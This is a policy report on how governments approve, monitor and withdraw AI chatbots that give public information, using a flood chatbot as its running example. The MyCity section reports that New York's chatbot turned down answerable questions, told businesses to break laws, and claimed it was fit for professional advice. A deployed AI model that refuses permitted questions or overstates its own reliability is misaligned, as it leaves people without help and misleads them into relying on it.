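- Test the AI in a way that reflects the results expected in real use. An agency that cannot inspect a vendor's model can put questions to the service and study its answers.
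- Complete an impact assessment that covers the service's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its costs, its possible effects on the public and the dates for reassessing it. The assessment must also consider the effects of not using AI, so the harm from withholding a service counts.
- Have somebody in the agency who took no part in development review the assessment. Their comments go to the person who will accept the risk.
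- Obtain that person's signature.

An official can therefore approve the chatbot on another official's advice, and neither has to know anything about floods. The memorandum also sets no maximum error rate. An agency that found dangerous errors in 5% of the chatbot's answers and recorded the result would still have met the duty to test, though it might not be able to defend approving the chatbot.

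The memorandum also does not require a person to approve messages. It requires human oversight that suits the use, and Vought gives the example of an automated safety mechanism that must act immediately, so waiting for a person's approval would be impractical. The same reasoning could apply to the NWS's one-minute translation route.

A waiver is one of two ways around the safeguards. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding, in writing, that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and must recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it. A weather service could seek a waiver because review would delay a tornado warning. The earlier comparison between the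 harm a review prevents and the harm it causes would be good evidence for the request.

Pilots are exempt from the safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable and let people opt in and out where possible. A pilot of a public information service still releases information to the public, so the agency should keep its own sign-off and limit on harm.

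If a high-impact use does not meet the requirements, the agency must safely stop using the AI. Agencies had until April 2026 to document their compliance. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person whom the chatbot misled could not use it to make a claim. It also covers only federal agencies, so it would not have applied to the Alabama county manager who published the wrong hurricane graphic.

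Some duties apply even to AI that is not high-impact. Most agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year, and each should have a policy on generative AI. Vought also refers agencies to OMB's standards for the information they release, which carry out the Information Quality Act and give people a way to ask an agency to correct its information. These standards may suit a flood chatbot better than the AI rules do, because they apply to information whether or not it leads to a decision. However, the correction procedure is far too slow to help during a flood.

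### Canada: expert review, but only for decisions

Canada requires outside scrutiny of fewer services than the United States does, but the scrutiny it requires is greater. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning official decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

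The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists a chatbot that directs a client to government websites as out of scope, and one that officers use to recommend a course of action as in scope. The flood chatbot writes its own advice, and the guide has no example quite like it. But the advice doesn't change people's legal position, so the directive probably doesn't apply. Requirements on privacy, security and information management still apply, and the guide suggests that departments consider following the directive voluntarily for systems outside its scope.

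The tax agency's chatbot falls outside the directive for a second reason. The law that set up the Canada Revenue Agency excludes the whole agency, whatever decisions it uses software to make.

If officials began using the flood chatbot to summarise households' circumstances and decide who received relief payments, the directive would apply, even if an officer made every final decision. It would also apply to a pilot that affected real claimants, whereas a pilot under the American rules could be exempt.

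The department would first complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system a level from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact). From level 2 upwards, it needs a peer review. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* sets out how this works:

1. The department chooses at least one expert at levels 2 and 3, and at least two at level 4. They should have five years of relevant work experience, or a combination of education and experience that the department accepts.
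2. The experts declare any conflicts of interest, such as having helped to design the system.
3. They check the impact assessment, the data, the model, the tests and the plans for managing risk. The guide suggests allowing one to three months.
4. Their report separates minor issues from major ones, which often require substantial changes before launch.
5. The department replies, and the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme considers the report and the reply.
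6. The department publishes the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into production.

The experts advise the official, who makes the decision. A department can reject a recommendation if it explains why. Publication still gives Canadian reviewers some leverage, because a minister's staff will be reluctant to launch a system soon after experts have publicly called it unsafe. The American memorandum requires only that the reviewer's comments reach the person accepting the risk.

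The guide asks for technical and ethical expertise, such as computer science and privacy. A department could meet this request with a statistician and an ethicist, who might both miss a chatbot confusing a flood watch with a flood warning, so a department reviewing a flood service should also include a flood forecaster.

Higher-level systems have also needed more senior approval. Under the directive in force in April 2024, the head of the department had to approve a level 3 system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, had to approve a level 4 system. The Treasury Board could respond to a breach with any measure that it considered appropriate and that the Financial Administration Act allowed.

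For information services outside the directive, Canada relies more on public disclosure. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026) describes a public register of where and how federal institutions use AI. The register is useful for finding out that a chatbot exists, but an entry is not evidence that anyone has approved the chatbot's answers.

### Britain and Australia: records and named officials

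The British government's AI Playbook, published in 2025, is guidance for departments and carries no penalties. It recognises that nobody can check a chatbot's answers as it gives them, and advises teams to test such tools fully before release and check them regularly afterwards. It leaves the department to decide what counts as a good enough result.

Service assessments are more formal. A panel examines a digital service against the government's Service Standard, which covers areas including users' needs, security and reliability. The panel's expertise is in building digital services, so it may have no one who can judge flood advice. The assessments were designed mainly for transactions, such as applying for a licence, so the team behind an information chatbot should confirm early whether the chatbot needs an assessment.

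Britain's clearest requirement for a chatbot is a published record under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which is mandatory for central government departments and many of the public bodies they oversee. The standard covers tools that influence decisions and tools that interact directly with the public, so a public-facing chatbot is covered even if it influences no decisions. In the October 2025 record for GOV.UK Chat, cited earlier, the team describes the tool, its testing and its risks, but no expert has to approve the description.

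Much depends on the development team, as a minister's written answer from March 2026 illustrates (reproduced by Parallel Parliament). Asked what safeguards would make GOV.UK Chat reliable, she described the measures its developers had taken but did not mention any accuracy standard the chatbot had to meet.

Australia puts more weight on making named people accountable. Since 2024, its Policy for the responsible use of AI in government has required agencies to designate accountable officials and publish a statement about how they use AI. The second version, which took effect in December 2025, adds an accountable owner for each significant use and an impact assessment, with the new duties phased in afterwards. A chatbot that answers the public without human review should fall within its scope. The Australian model comes closest to the accountable owner described earlier, but it doesn't require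 the owner to understand floods, so an owner without that knowledge will need somebody who has it.

### The European Union: label it or review it

The EU's AI Act reaches information services directly, mainly by requiring them to disclose their use of AI. Article 50 contains three duties that matter here:

- **Chatbot notice.** Providers of chatbots must make sure people know that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. As Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains, this applies whatever the system's level of risk.
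- **Label on published text.** Deployers must disclose that AI generated or altered a text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.
- **Machine-readable marking.** Providers must mark generated content so that software can recognise it.

A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a public authority can be either. An agency that hires a company to build a flood chatbot and releases it under the agency's name is likely to be both, and cannot leave these duties to the contractor.

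The 2026 amendments caused some confusion about dates. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that they took effect on 27 July and that their most important change postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The chatbot notice and the label on text were not delayed and have applied since 2 August 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that only the marking duty within Article 50 received extra time. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with it, so all three duties apply in late 2026.

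The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50 include examples that closely fit weather services. A meteorological institute that posts an AI-generated storm warning on social media must label the post. An AI-generated safety warning needs no label if a public official approves it before release and the civil protection agency takes responsibility for it. An AI summary that only the chatbot's user can see is not "published", so the flood chatbot's private answers require the chatbot notice but no separate label. If the agency copied one of those answers onto its website, the labelling duty would begin.

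The European Commission's guidelines on AI transparency obligations are its own interpretation of the law, and a court could interpret it differently. In July, the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) stated that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once translations were ready. By November, its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages.

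### What counts as a review under Article 50

For the exemption, people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. The alternative is editorial control, in which a responsible editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on its substance. A quick look, spell-checking, automated review and approval without real engagement do not count.

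A European agency running a programme like San Juan's could not claim the exemption for a translation that nobody had examined and that the system released when the hour for editing ran out. Using software to compare place names would not qualify the translation either.

The exemption also ends if AI makes a substantive change after the review. If a forecaster approves a flood warning in German and a model then translates it into Turkish, the Turkish text needs a label unless somebody reviews it as well. The translation does not affect whether the German text needs one.

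The guidelines have no example of sentences that experts approved in advance. If experts have checked every sentence and ordinary software only adds the place and time, the agency has a good case for the exemption, because no AI has changed the text since their review. The case is weaker if a model rewrites the sentences to make them fit together. Text that AI generated before 2 August 2026 still needs a label if the agency publishes it after that date without review. An office with an archive of machine-translated sentences should check them before relying on the exemption.

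Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text. An organisation, a person or the holder of a particular post can have it, and their identity and contact details should be easy to find. Those details can go in the terms and conditions, but readers must be able to see the AI label when they first encounter the text. A chatbot should give its notice at the start of each session.

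No outside body has to approve the text or the chatbot. The agency needs to be able to show that it complied with the duties. For labels and marking, it can do this by following a code of practice published in June 2026. If it doesn't sign the code, the Commission expects it to explain its own measures, for instance by comparing them with the code's.

A breach of Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The limit for the EU's own institutions is €750,000. Under the Act, each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so an agency needs to check national law. Anyone who believes an agency has broken the rules can complain to the supervising authority, which may also act without a complaint.

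Article 50 does little to prevent dangerous errors. A storm warning that names the wrong town still meets the labelling duty if it has a label. A reviewed warning needs no label, although the experiments in the previous section suggest that reviewers miss many errors. If an agency has ten minutes before a flash flood and its tests support release, it should label the warning and send it, because delaying it for review just to avoid the label would put people in danger. When a text is less urgent, the agency can have an expert review it and still keep the label.

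### Weather services: verification and the right to warn

The WMO considers rigorous verification essential before weather services use AI products operationally. It also says human experts are responsible for evaluating AI output, interpreting its uncertainty and turning it into action. This is the closest thing to a general demand for expert involvement in AI weather services, but the WMO cannot enforce it with a fine or a ban.

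This verification mostly concerns predictions. WMO expert bodies are developing ways to compare AI systems with physics-based ones on forecast skill, physical consistency, robustness and performance in different regions. These comparisons would not show whether a language model had left out the instruction to move to higher ground, so the agency also needs the tests of wording described earlier.

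In *Forecasting the Future*, published by the WMO, Jean, Pappenberger and colleagues (2025) accept that weather services will have to consider where people should stay involved now that language models can write forecasts and warnings. They expect that some routine forecasts may become fully automated, while warnings that protect lives will probably remain under expert scrutiny. They don't specify when that scrutiny has to happen, so approving a warning's sentences in advance could qualify.

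The WMO also insists that national weather and hydrological services remain the authoritative source of public warnings. Its congress stressed this role in October 2025 when it endorsed wider use of AI in forecasting. AI has made it easy to produce more warnings, and if several organisations issue different ones for the same river, people may waste time working out which to believe.

Some countries restrict by law who can issue public warnings. Under Japan's Meteorological Service Act, only the Japan Meteorological Agency may issue warnings of severe weather, earthquakes, tsunamis and floods, apart from exceptions set by cabinet order. Anyone who issues an unauthorised warning can be fined. Private companies must also get the agency's permission before running a forecasting business.

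Broadcasters in Japan routinely pass on official warnings, and a chatbot that repeats one accurately is doing much the same. But if the chatbot combines a rainfall forecast with a river level and tells a user that there is a flood warning for their street when the agency has issued none, the operator may have issued a warning without the right to do so. The law depends on who issues the warning, so a good test score or an expert's approval would not solve this, and even a correct prediction could be unlawful.

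In Japan, the mayor generally issues evacuation orders. A flood chatbot there would have to distinguish these orders from warnings and avoid turning general advice to be ready into an order to leave. The simplest safeguard is to insert official warnings and evacuation orders word for word, with the issuer's name and the time, and have the model write only the accompanying explanation.

### One flood chatbot under every rule

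The table applies each rule to the same chatbot, as if an agency where the rule applies were about to release it. The chatbot gives private answers based on official guidance and current warnings, and is not used to decide anyone's benefits or rights.

| Rule | Does it cover the chatbot? | What must exist before release | Who or what it requires | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Arguable; yes if the agency finds it high-impact | Tests, impact assessment and internal review | An official, who signs to accept the risk | The agency must stop using the AI |
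| Canada's directive | Probably not | Nothing under the directive | No one; an expert if it supports decisions at level 2 or above | Treasury Board measures, if in scope |
| UK transparency standard | Yes, for the bodies it binds | A public record; the AI Playbook also advises testing | Disclosure only | No fine |
| Australia's policy | Probably | Impact assessment, as the new duties take effect | An official | No fine in the policy |
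| EU chatbot notice | Yes | A clear notice when a session starts | Disclosure only | Possible fine, depending on national law for public bodies |
| EU label on text | Only if the agency publishes the answers | A label, or a review and editorial responsibility | Disclosure, or a knowledgeable reviewer instead | As for the chatbot notice |
| WMO position | Yes, if a weather service runs it | Rigorous verification | An expert | No penalty |
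| Japan's warning law | Only if it issues warnings of its own | Legal authority to warn | The national weather agency | Possible fine |

Only the WMO's position clearly calls for an expert in this case, and it isn't binding. An agency that wants a flood specialist to approve the chatbot will have to write that requirement itself. It could voluntarily adopt Canada's published peer review, add a flood forecaster to the reviewers, and let them block the release if the chatbot exceeds the limit for dangerous errors.

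Adding a small feature to the chatbot can change which rules apply in several jurisdictions. If the chatbot starts to assess claims for flood relief, Canada's directive applies, and the American presumption of high impact probably does too, because it covers benefit decisions. The chatbot might also become a high-risk system under the EU's postponed rules. If it begins posting a daily flood summary on the agency's website, the EU's labelling duty applies unless somebody reviews each summary. If a developer lets it estimate the danger on streets with no official warning, an agency in Japan may need to remove that feature, even if the estimates are accurate.

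## Recording the approval, watching the service and withdrawing it

An official approves one version of an AI information service, which experts have tested on particular questions in particular languages. A year later the service may have a new model and cover new subjects, while staff still think of it as approved. The agency therefore needs a written record detailed enough for a newcomer to tell whether the current version is the one the experts tested.

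### The approval record

The table shows what the record could contain for the flood chatbot in the previous section. All the details are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Explaining official flood warnings and guidance to the public in one region |
| Excluded questions | Whether a particular house will flood, medical emergencies, claims for relief payments |
| Model and prompt | The exact version of the model, and a stored copy of the prompt |
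| Source data | 140 guidance pages as they stood on the test date, and the official warning feed |
| Languages | English only |
| Test results by severity | In a random sample of 2,995 answers: no dangerous errors, 21 misleading, 96 harmless. Owner's limit for dangerous errors: 0.1% |
| Unresolved risks | Few test cases about dam failures; the search sometimes confuses two villages with the same name |
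| Named reviewers | A flood forecaster for the content and an evaluator for the tests, with what each signature covers |
| Accountable owner | The head of flood warning, and a named deputy for nights and weekends |
| Conditions | Experts read 300 answers a week; evacuation questions get stored answers only |
| Expiry date | 12 months after release |

The entry for unresolved risks is the easiest to leave blank, but it is probably the most useful later. If the chatbot sends somebody to the wrong village, the owner can see at once from this entry that the testers knew about the problem and what they did about it.

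A public register is a poor substitute for this record. New York City's register, like Canada's, shows that a tool exists but not that anyone approved it. It has 18 entries for each tool, according to the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). These cover the tool's purpose, data, vendor and degree of autonomy, but not its test results, known faults, reviewers or expiry date.

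The expiry date makes the owner decide again even if nothing seems to have gone wrong. OMB's memorandum M-25-21 requires US agencies to periodically update their impact assessments for high-impact AI but sets no interval, so each agency has to choose its own.

### Changes that reopen the approval

| Change | What could go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It makes new dangerous errors even if its average score is higher | The full random sample and the difficult cases |
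| New prompt | The old wording was preventing an error that nobody had traced to it | The difficult cases and quiet days, plus a random sample if the change affects most answers |
| New data feed or pages | The search picks the wrong page, or the software misreads a test alert | Missing, late and contradictory data, and the old questions |
| New language | A term changes its meaning or loses its urgency | The full sample, with fluent reviewers |
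| New hazard or subject | Advice that is right for a tornado is dangerous in a flood | A separate sample, and approval by an expert in that hazard |

An agency that rents a model should require the vendor by contract to announce changes in advance. It should also keep the last approved version ready to run, so staff can go back to it if a new version fails.

Some changes can't wait for a full test, which takes experts 50 hours of reading. If a new line in the prompt would stop a dangerous answer, the owner can approve the line for a few days after a short test on known cases. The approval should lapse unless the experts finish the full test in that time.

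An approved answer can also become wrong without any change to the software, because the law or the weather service's advice has changed. Each stored answer therefore needs its own review date, and whoever changes a rule should have to tell the service's owner.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

On 16 October 2023, Mayor Eric Adams announced the MyCity chatbot, which was meant to help business owners deal with city government. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (2023) called it a pilot. It drew on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages for businesses, and Adams promised "accurate and correct information", according to Our Time Press' *Mayor Adams Launches Artificial Intelligence to Improve City Services*. The city's register dates its first use to September, so the release may have come before the announcement.

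Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, later told the city council that his staff had done substantial testing before launch. In the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities* (2024), he also described "sentiment testing", in which members of the public tried the chatbot and said what they thought of its look and feel. Such testing is useful for design but doesn't test accuracy.

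On 29 March 2024 the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY reported that the chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* recounts that the chatbot said employers could take workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in New York, although landlords can reject these tenants in rare circumstances.

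Four days later Adams said the chatbot would stay online while staff fixed it. The city strengthened the warnings on the chatbot's page, which now called it a "beta product" and told people not to use its answers as legal or professional advice. But when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. A reader who saw both statements had no good way to tell which was right, whatever the warning's legal effect.

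The errors continued that week. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City’s AI chatbot has been telling businesses*, reported that the chatbot wrongly suggested an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* (The Star, 2024) reported that the city's technology office expected to "significantly mitigate inaccurate answers" as soon as the following week. When Entrepreneur tested the chatbot, some of the reported answers were correct, but it still gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour instead of the new rate of $16. An employer who paid that rate would underpay a full-time worker by about $2,000 a year.

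Adams argued that real users have to try new technology before anyone can fix its problems. He was partly right, because citizens phrase questions in ways that testers never think of. But reporters had found these errors with ordinary questions about tips, cash and wages, which an employment lawyer could have written before launch. The city could also have kept the chatbot online but blocked questions about employment and housing until experts had approved the answers. It seems to have moved some way towards this later. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses* (2026) reports that the city improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would take.

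The chatbot then changed repeatedly. New York City's *2024 Compliance Report for Local Law 94 of 2022* lists several rounds of prompt changes in April, a new OpenAI model in May, another in June and translation fixes in September. In March 2025 the city added content from 311, its general enquiry service. All these changes belong in the table above.

### What the auditors found

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (30 December 2025) covers the whole MyCity programme, which had cost more than $100 million. The chatbot was a small part of the programme, but the auditors tested its answers and asked for evidence of the city's own checks.

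| Check | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Testing for wrong answers | A one-page summary of a test from 2023, too brief to show whether it had covered inaccurate or inconsistent answers |
| Repeating a question | The chatbot declined a question about a restaurant's rubbish, then answered the same question in detail |
| Ordinary phrasing | It gave no useful answer about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but answered when the auditors reordered the words |
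| Needless refusals | The office's own analysis of 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered found that it had not answered 23 |
| Weekly monitoring | The August 2025 report recorded no inconsistent answers |
| An end to the trial | The office had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing |

In its written reply to the audit, the technology office said that it reviewed answers weekly and tried to make the chatbot fail, and it put the chatbot's accuracy at 95–99% (New York City Comptroller, 2025). But the test summary it supplied was from 2023, before the model was changed twice and the 311 content was added.

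The office had also calculated accuracy by dividing the number of accurate answers by the number of prompts in its records, instead of the number of questions people asked. For example, 950 accurate answers would give an accuracy of 95% if divided by 1,000 recorded prompts, but 86% if divided by 1,100 questions. When the auditors divided by the number of questions for August 2025, they got an accuracy of between 84.8% and 92.7%.

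The auditors and the office disagreed in the same way about user feedback. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 of them left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Fifty of those ratings were negative. The auditors reported this as 71% of the people who responded. It is also about 2% of all questions, which is close to the figure the office preferred. Neither percentage shows how often the answers were wrong, because annoyed users may be more likely to respond and users who believe a wrong answer have no reason to complain.

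The office objected that the auditors relied on isolated examples. This was a fair objection, because the auditors did not try to estimate how often the chatbot was wrong. But the office's accuracy figure, like GOV.UK Chat's, doesn't show how many of the errors were dangerous.

The office rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations and chose to make no changes, according to a one-page summary by the New York City Comptroller (2025). A month later a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving of around half a million dollars. By 4 February 2026 the city had taken it down, more than 22 months after the first reports of illegal advice. The errors played a part, since a member of Mamdani's transition team had seen those reports, but the city removed the chatbot as part of a search for budget cuts. If the city had agreed on a stopping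 rule before launch, officials could have applied it in April 2024.

### A stopping rule

Suppose experts read a random sample of 300 answers every week. If the true rate of dangerous errors is p, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^300

At a rate of 1%, this is about 95%. At 0.2%, it is about 45%. The owner can stop the service at the first error or wait for more:

| Stop the service when the week's sample has | Chance of stopping if the true rate is 1% | Chance of stopping if it is 0.2% |
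|---|---|---|
| 1 or more dangerous errors | 95% | 45% |
| 2 or more | 80% | 12% |
| 3 or more | 58% | 2% |

If the owner considers a 1% rate of dangerous answers unacceptable and 0.2% tolerable, the first rule stops the bad service almost at once but also stops the tolerable one about every other week. Citizens could not rely on the service being available, and staff might get used to restarting it without investigating. The third rule rarely stops the tolerable service, but it leaves the bad one running in 42% of weeks. If the service gives 20,000 answers a week, each extra week at 1% means about 200 more dangerous answers.

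If the owner also stops the service whenever four weeks of samples contain six or more dangerous errors, the chance of stopping is about 98% when the rate of such errors is 1% and 4% when it is 0.2%. The four-week rule is better for catching a persistent problem, while the weekly rule reacts faster to a sudden failure.

The number of errors that should stop a service depends on the owner's limit. If the limit is 0.05%, as in the benefits example, a service with ten times that error rate would produce three or more errors in a sample of 300 in only about 19% of weeks. Stopping at the first error would catch that service in 78% of weeks, but would also stop a service exactly at the limit in 14% of weeks.

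These figures assume that experts notice every dangerous error in the sample. If they catch only 60%, a true rate of 1% looks like 0.6%, and the chance of finding three errors falls from 58% to 27%. The agency should therefore plant errors in the monitoring sample too.

Software may shorten the wait. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that combines a small number of human labels with labels from an AI model. In its tests, the method raised the alarm sooner on average and kept false alarms below the target rate. It worked better when the labelling model was more accurate, so an agency would first have to check that model against its own experts, especially on omissions.

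Experts can also choose a second sample to read, based on risk. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that an answer's priority for review should depend on how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm it could do, what the review costs and whether anyone can still do something about it. A doubtful answer about tonight's flood would come before an equally doubtful one about last month's. As in the release test, the owner should keep these results separate from those of the random sample.

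An error in one service may also indicate a problem in another. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025), a paper on health care, argues that checking each task separately can miss weaknesses the tasks share. If a weather service uses one translation model for both marine forecasts and tornado warnings, a mistranslated "watch" in a marine forecast is a reason to check the tornado warnings the same day.

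### When one error is enough

The three-error rule uses each error as evidence of how often the service is wrong. A confirmed error that could kill someone is also evidence of a particular fault, and the service may give the same answer to the next person who asks. In a sample of 300 from 20,000 answers, each error found represents about 67 in the week's output. If only one is found, the true number could be much smaller or several hundred.

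The owner should therefore decide in advance that one confirmed life-threatening error stops at least the affected part of the service, whoever reports it. If a flood chatbot tells someone to drive through moving water, staff should immediately block all its travel advice and replace it with an approved answer. If they can't tell how far the fault extends, they should stop the whole chatbot. They should restart it only after they have found the cause and tested the fix, or have permanently blocked the subject.

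Stopping a service can also cause harm. Turning off Spanish tornado warnings because of one bad translation could leave people with no warning during the next storm. The earlier comparison with the harm of issuing nothing still applies, and it usually favours switching to approved sentences over shutting the service down or leaving it unchanged.

The official on duty must be able to withdraw the service without waiting for a weekly meeting. The agency also should not wait for complaints to build up. New York's small business department received only 16 questions or complaints about the whole MyCity business site in 2024, although more than 19,000 people had used the chatbot by that September, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Launch and features of the MyCity business portal* (2024).

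### Reaching people who saw the wrong message

Taking an answer offline protects future readers but doesn't help people who have already acted on it or are about to. After the reports of illegal advice, New York's staff searched the chatbot's records for every instance of the reported questions. Fraser said there were very few other cases, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). This was the right place to start, but such a search can miss people who worded the question differently. Staff should also search the answers, for example for any mention of tips.

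Even then, the city could not easily have contacted the people who received wrong answers. citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024) records Fraser telling the council that the city kept the questions and answers but no identifying information. This anonymity protects people who ask about debts or immigration, and an agency shouldn't give it up lightly. It can instead let users leave an email address for corrections, or show a notice in the app when the same device returns. It can also publish the wrong answer beside the right one and brief its helpline staff.

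A wrong warning should be corrected quickly, through the same channels and in the same area as the original. The correction should state what was wrong before giving the right information, because people may otherwise take it for a second warning about a different danger. An expert should check the correction before it is issued. The Missoula office deleted its map with the invented towns, but the replacement also had mistakes.

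For each output, the log should contain:

- the question or source text, the output and the time,
- the version of the model, the prompt and any stored sentences,
- the pages, weather data and alerts that the system used,
- the name of anyone who approved or changed the output,
- any later correction, and how the agency sent it out.

Experts can use the log to replay an error and find its cause. The agency should keep the log at least until any harm would have come to light. Harm from a wrong answer about a storm may come to light within weeks, but someone given a wrong answer about tax may not find out until the following year.

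### What takes over

When New York closed its chatbot, it used the page to announce that the beta test had ended and to send people to NYC.gov, according to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot* (2026). That is a reasonable fallback for a service about business rules, and the page can also list the answers known to be wrong. A warning service needs a fixed page because an empty one could give the same false reassurance as a bad answer. The page has to say that the automatic service is unavailable and that warnings may still be active, and it should link to the official warnings.

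An agency with a stock of approved answers could also switch within minutes to a simpler chatbot that gives preset answers. New York's youth department has one for questions about after-school and family programmes, and it handles an average of 2,100 requests a day, according to City & State's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Staff can handle unusual cases better than a fixed page, but they must be available when the service fails. The City of Vancouver's *New AI chatbot improves access to City information and support* (2025) announced a chatbot that would run from 4:30 pm to 8:30 am, when staff were not answering live chats. On weekdays people could also phone between 7 am and 7 pm. If the chatbot failed at midnight, no agent would answer the phone until morning, so the city would need a fixed page as well.

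Staff should rehearse the switch at night or on a weekend and time it from the first report of a bad answer to the moment the fallback appears. A service that gives 20,000 answers a week gives about two a minute, so if the only person with the password takes an hour to reach, about 120 more people will get an answer from the faulty system.

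## Who answers for a wrong message

Some people will act on a wrong message before anyone can correct it. Someone must then explain and correct the error, someone may have to pay for the harm, and in serious cases an official may face discipline or prosecution. These responsibilities can fall on different people or organizations. An agency may owe compensation even if no individual did anything wrong, and an owner may have to explain an error that somebody else made.

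The table shows one reasonable way to divide the duties. The law often departs from it, above all on compensation.

| | Explaining | Correcting | Compensating | Discipline or prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Publishes the cause | Provides the staff and channels | Pays | Answers to courts and auditors |
| Accountable owner | Explains in their own name | Orders the correction | Does not pay personally | If they ignored a failed test or a known fault |
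| Expert reviewer | States what they checked | Checks the new wording | Does not pay | If they signed without reading or hid a problem |
| Supplier | Hands over its records | Repairs the model | Repays the agency if the contract says so | Penalties under the contract |
| Citizen | Owes no explanation | Reports the error if they notice it | Should not bear the loss, but often does | None for relying on the message honestly |

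The agency needs to agree on the supplier's responsibilities before release. After the false tsunami alert described earlier, AccuWeather blamed the NWS's codes and the NWS denied it, which didn't help the people who had received the alert. A contract can require the supplier to hand over its logs and explain a fault within a few days. The agency can then explain the error to the public even if the two still disagree about who should pay.

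### A company that had to pay for its chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36, applied within a week and got no refund.

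In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a wrong answer from the airline's chatbot as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that doing so caused a loss. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot.

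The link to the correct page did not help the airline, because the airline could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 plus interest and fees. The C$650.88 was the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the cost of the two bereavement fares.

This reasoning would suit a government chatbot that links to official guidance, but a public body's position may be different because the tribunal based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms without producing them, so a company that produced its terms might have had a stronger defence. Business Law Today also points out that the ruling came from a tribunal, not a court.

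### Why wrong official advice may not bind the government

Charles Richmond, a former civilian employee of the US Navy, received a disability annuity that he would lose if he earned too much. When he asked Navy staff about the limit, they gave him wrong information, orally and on an outdated official form. He earned more than the law allowed, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) denied him six months of benefits.

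An appeals court held that the government had to pay Richmond because it had misled him. The court applied estoppel, a rule that stops someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Office of Personnel Management (OPM) v. Richmond* (1990). Under the US Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only if Congress has authorised the payment, so an employee's mistake cannot create a right to benefits that the law does not allow. OPM explained in a later decision about annual leave that officials could otherwise commit public money against the wishes of Congress by making incorrect statements.

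The rule applies even when nobody disputes the facts. In another claim, OPM accepted that two senior officials had promised a man a waiver and that he had relied on the promise when he took a job. The officials had no authority to offer the waiver, and OPM denied the claim. The US Department of Justice's *209. Estoppel*, an archived page of its manual for civil cases, says more broadly that people cannot use estoppel to stop the federal government from enforcing public laws, even if they suffer hardship as a result.

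Someone who relies on wrong advice from a federal benefits chatbot would probably be in Richmond's position. A screenshot would prove what the chatbot told them but would not entitle them to the money.

In Britain, LITRG advises people who use GOV.UK Chat for tax questions that they remain responsible for following the tax rules. It suggests reading the linked guidance and taking screenshots of the answers. The person who gave a house to their sister would still owe any capital gains tax, whatever the chatbot had told them. British courts can sometimes hold a public body to a clear assurance under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, but a general answer from a service that "does not attempt to provide advice" would probably be a weak basis for such a claim.

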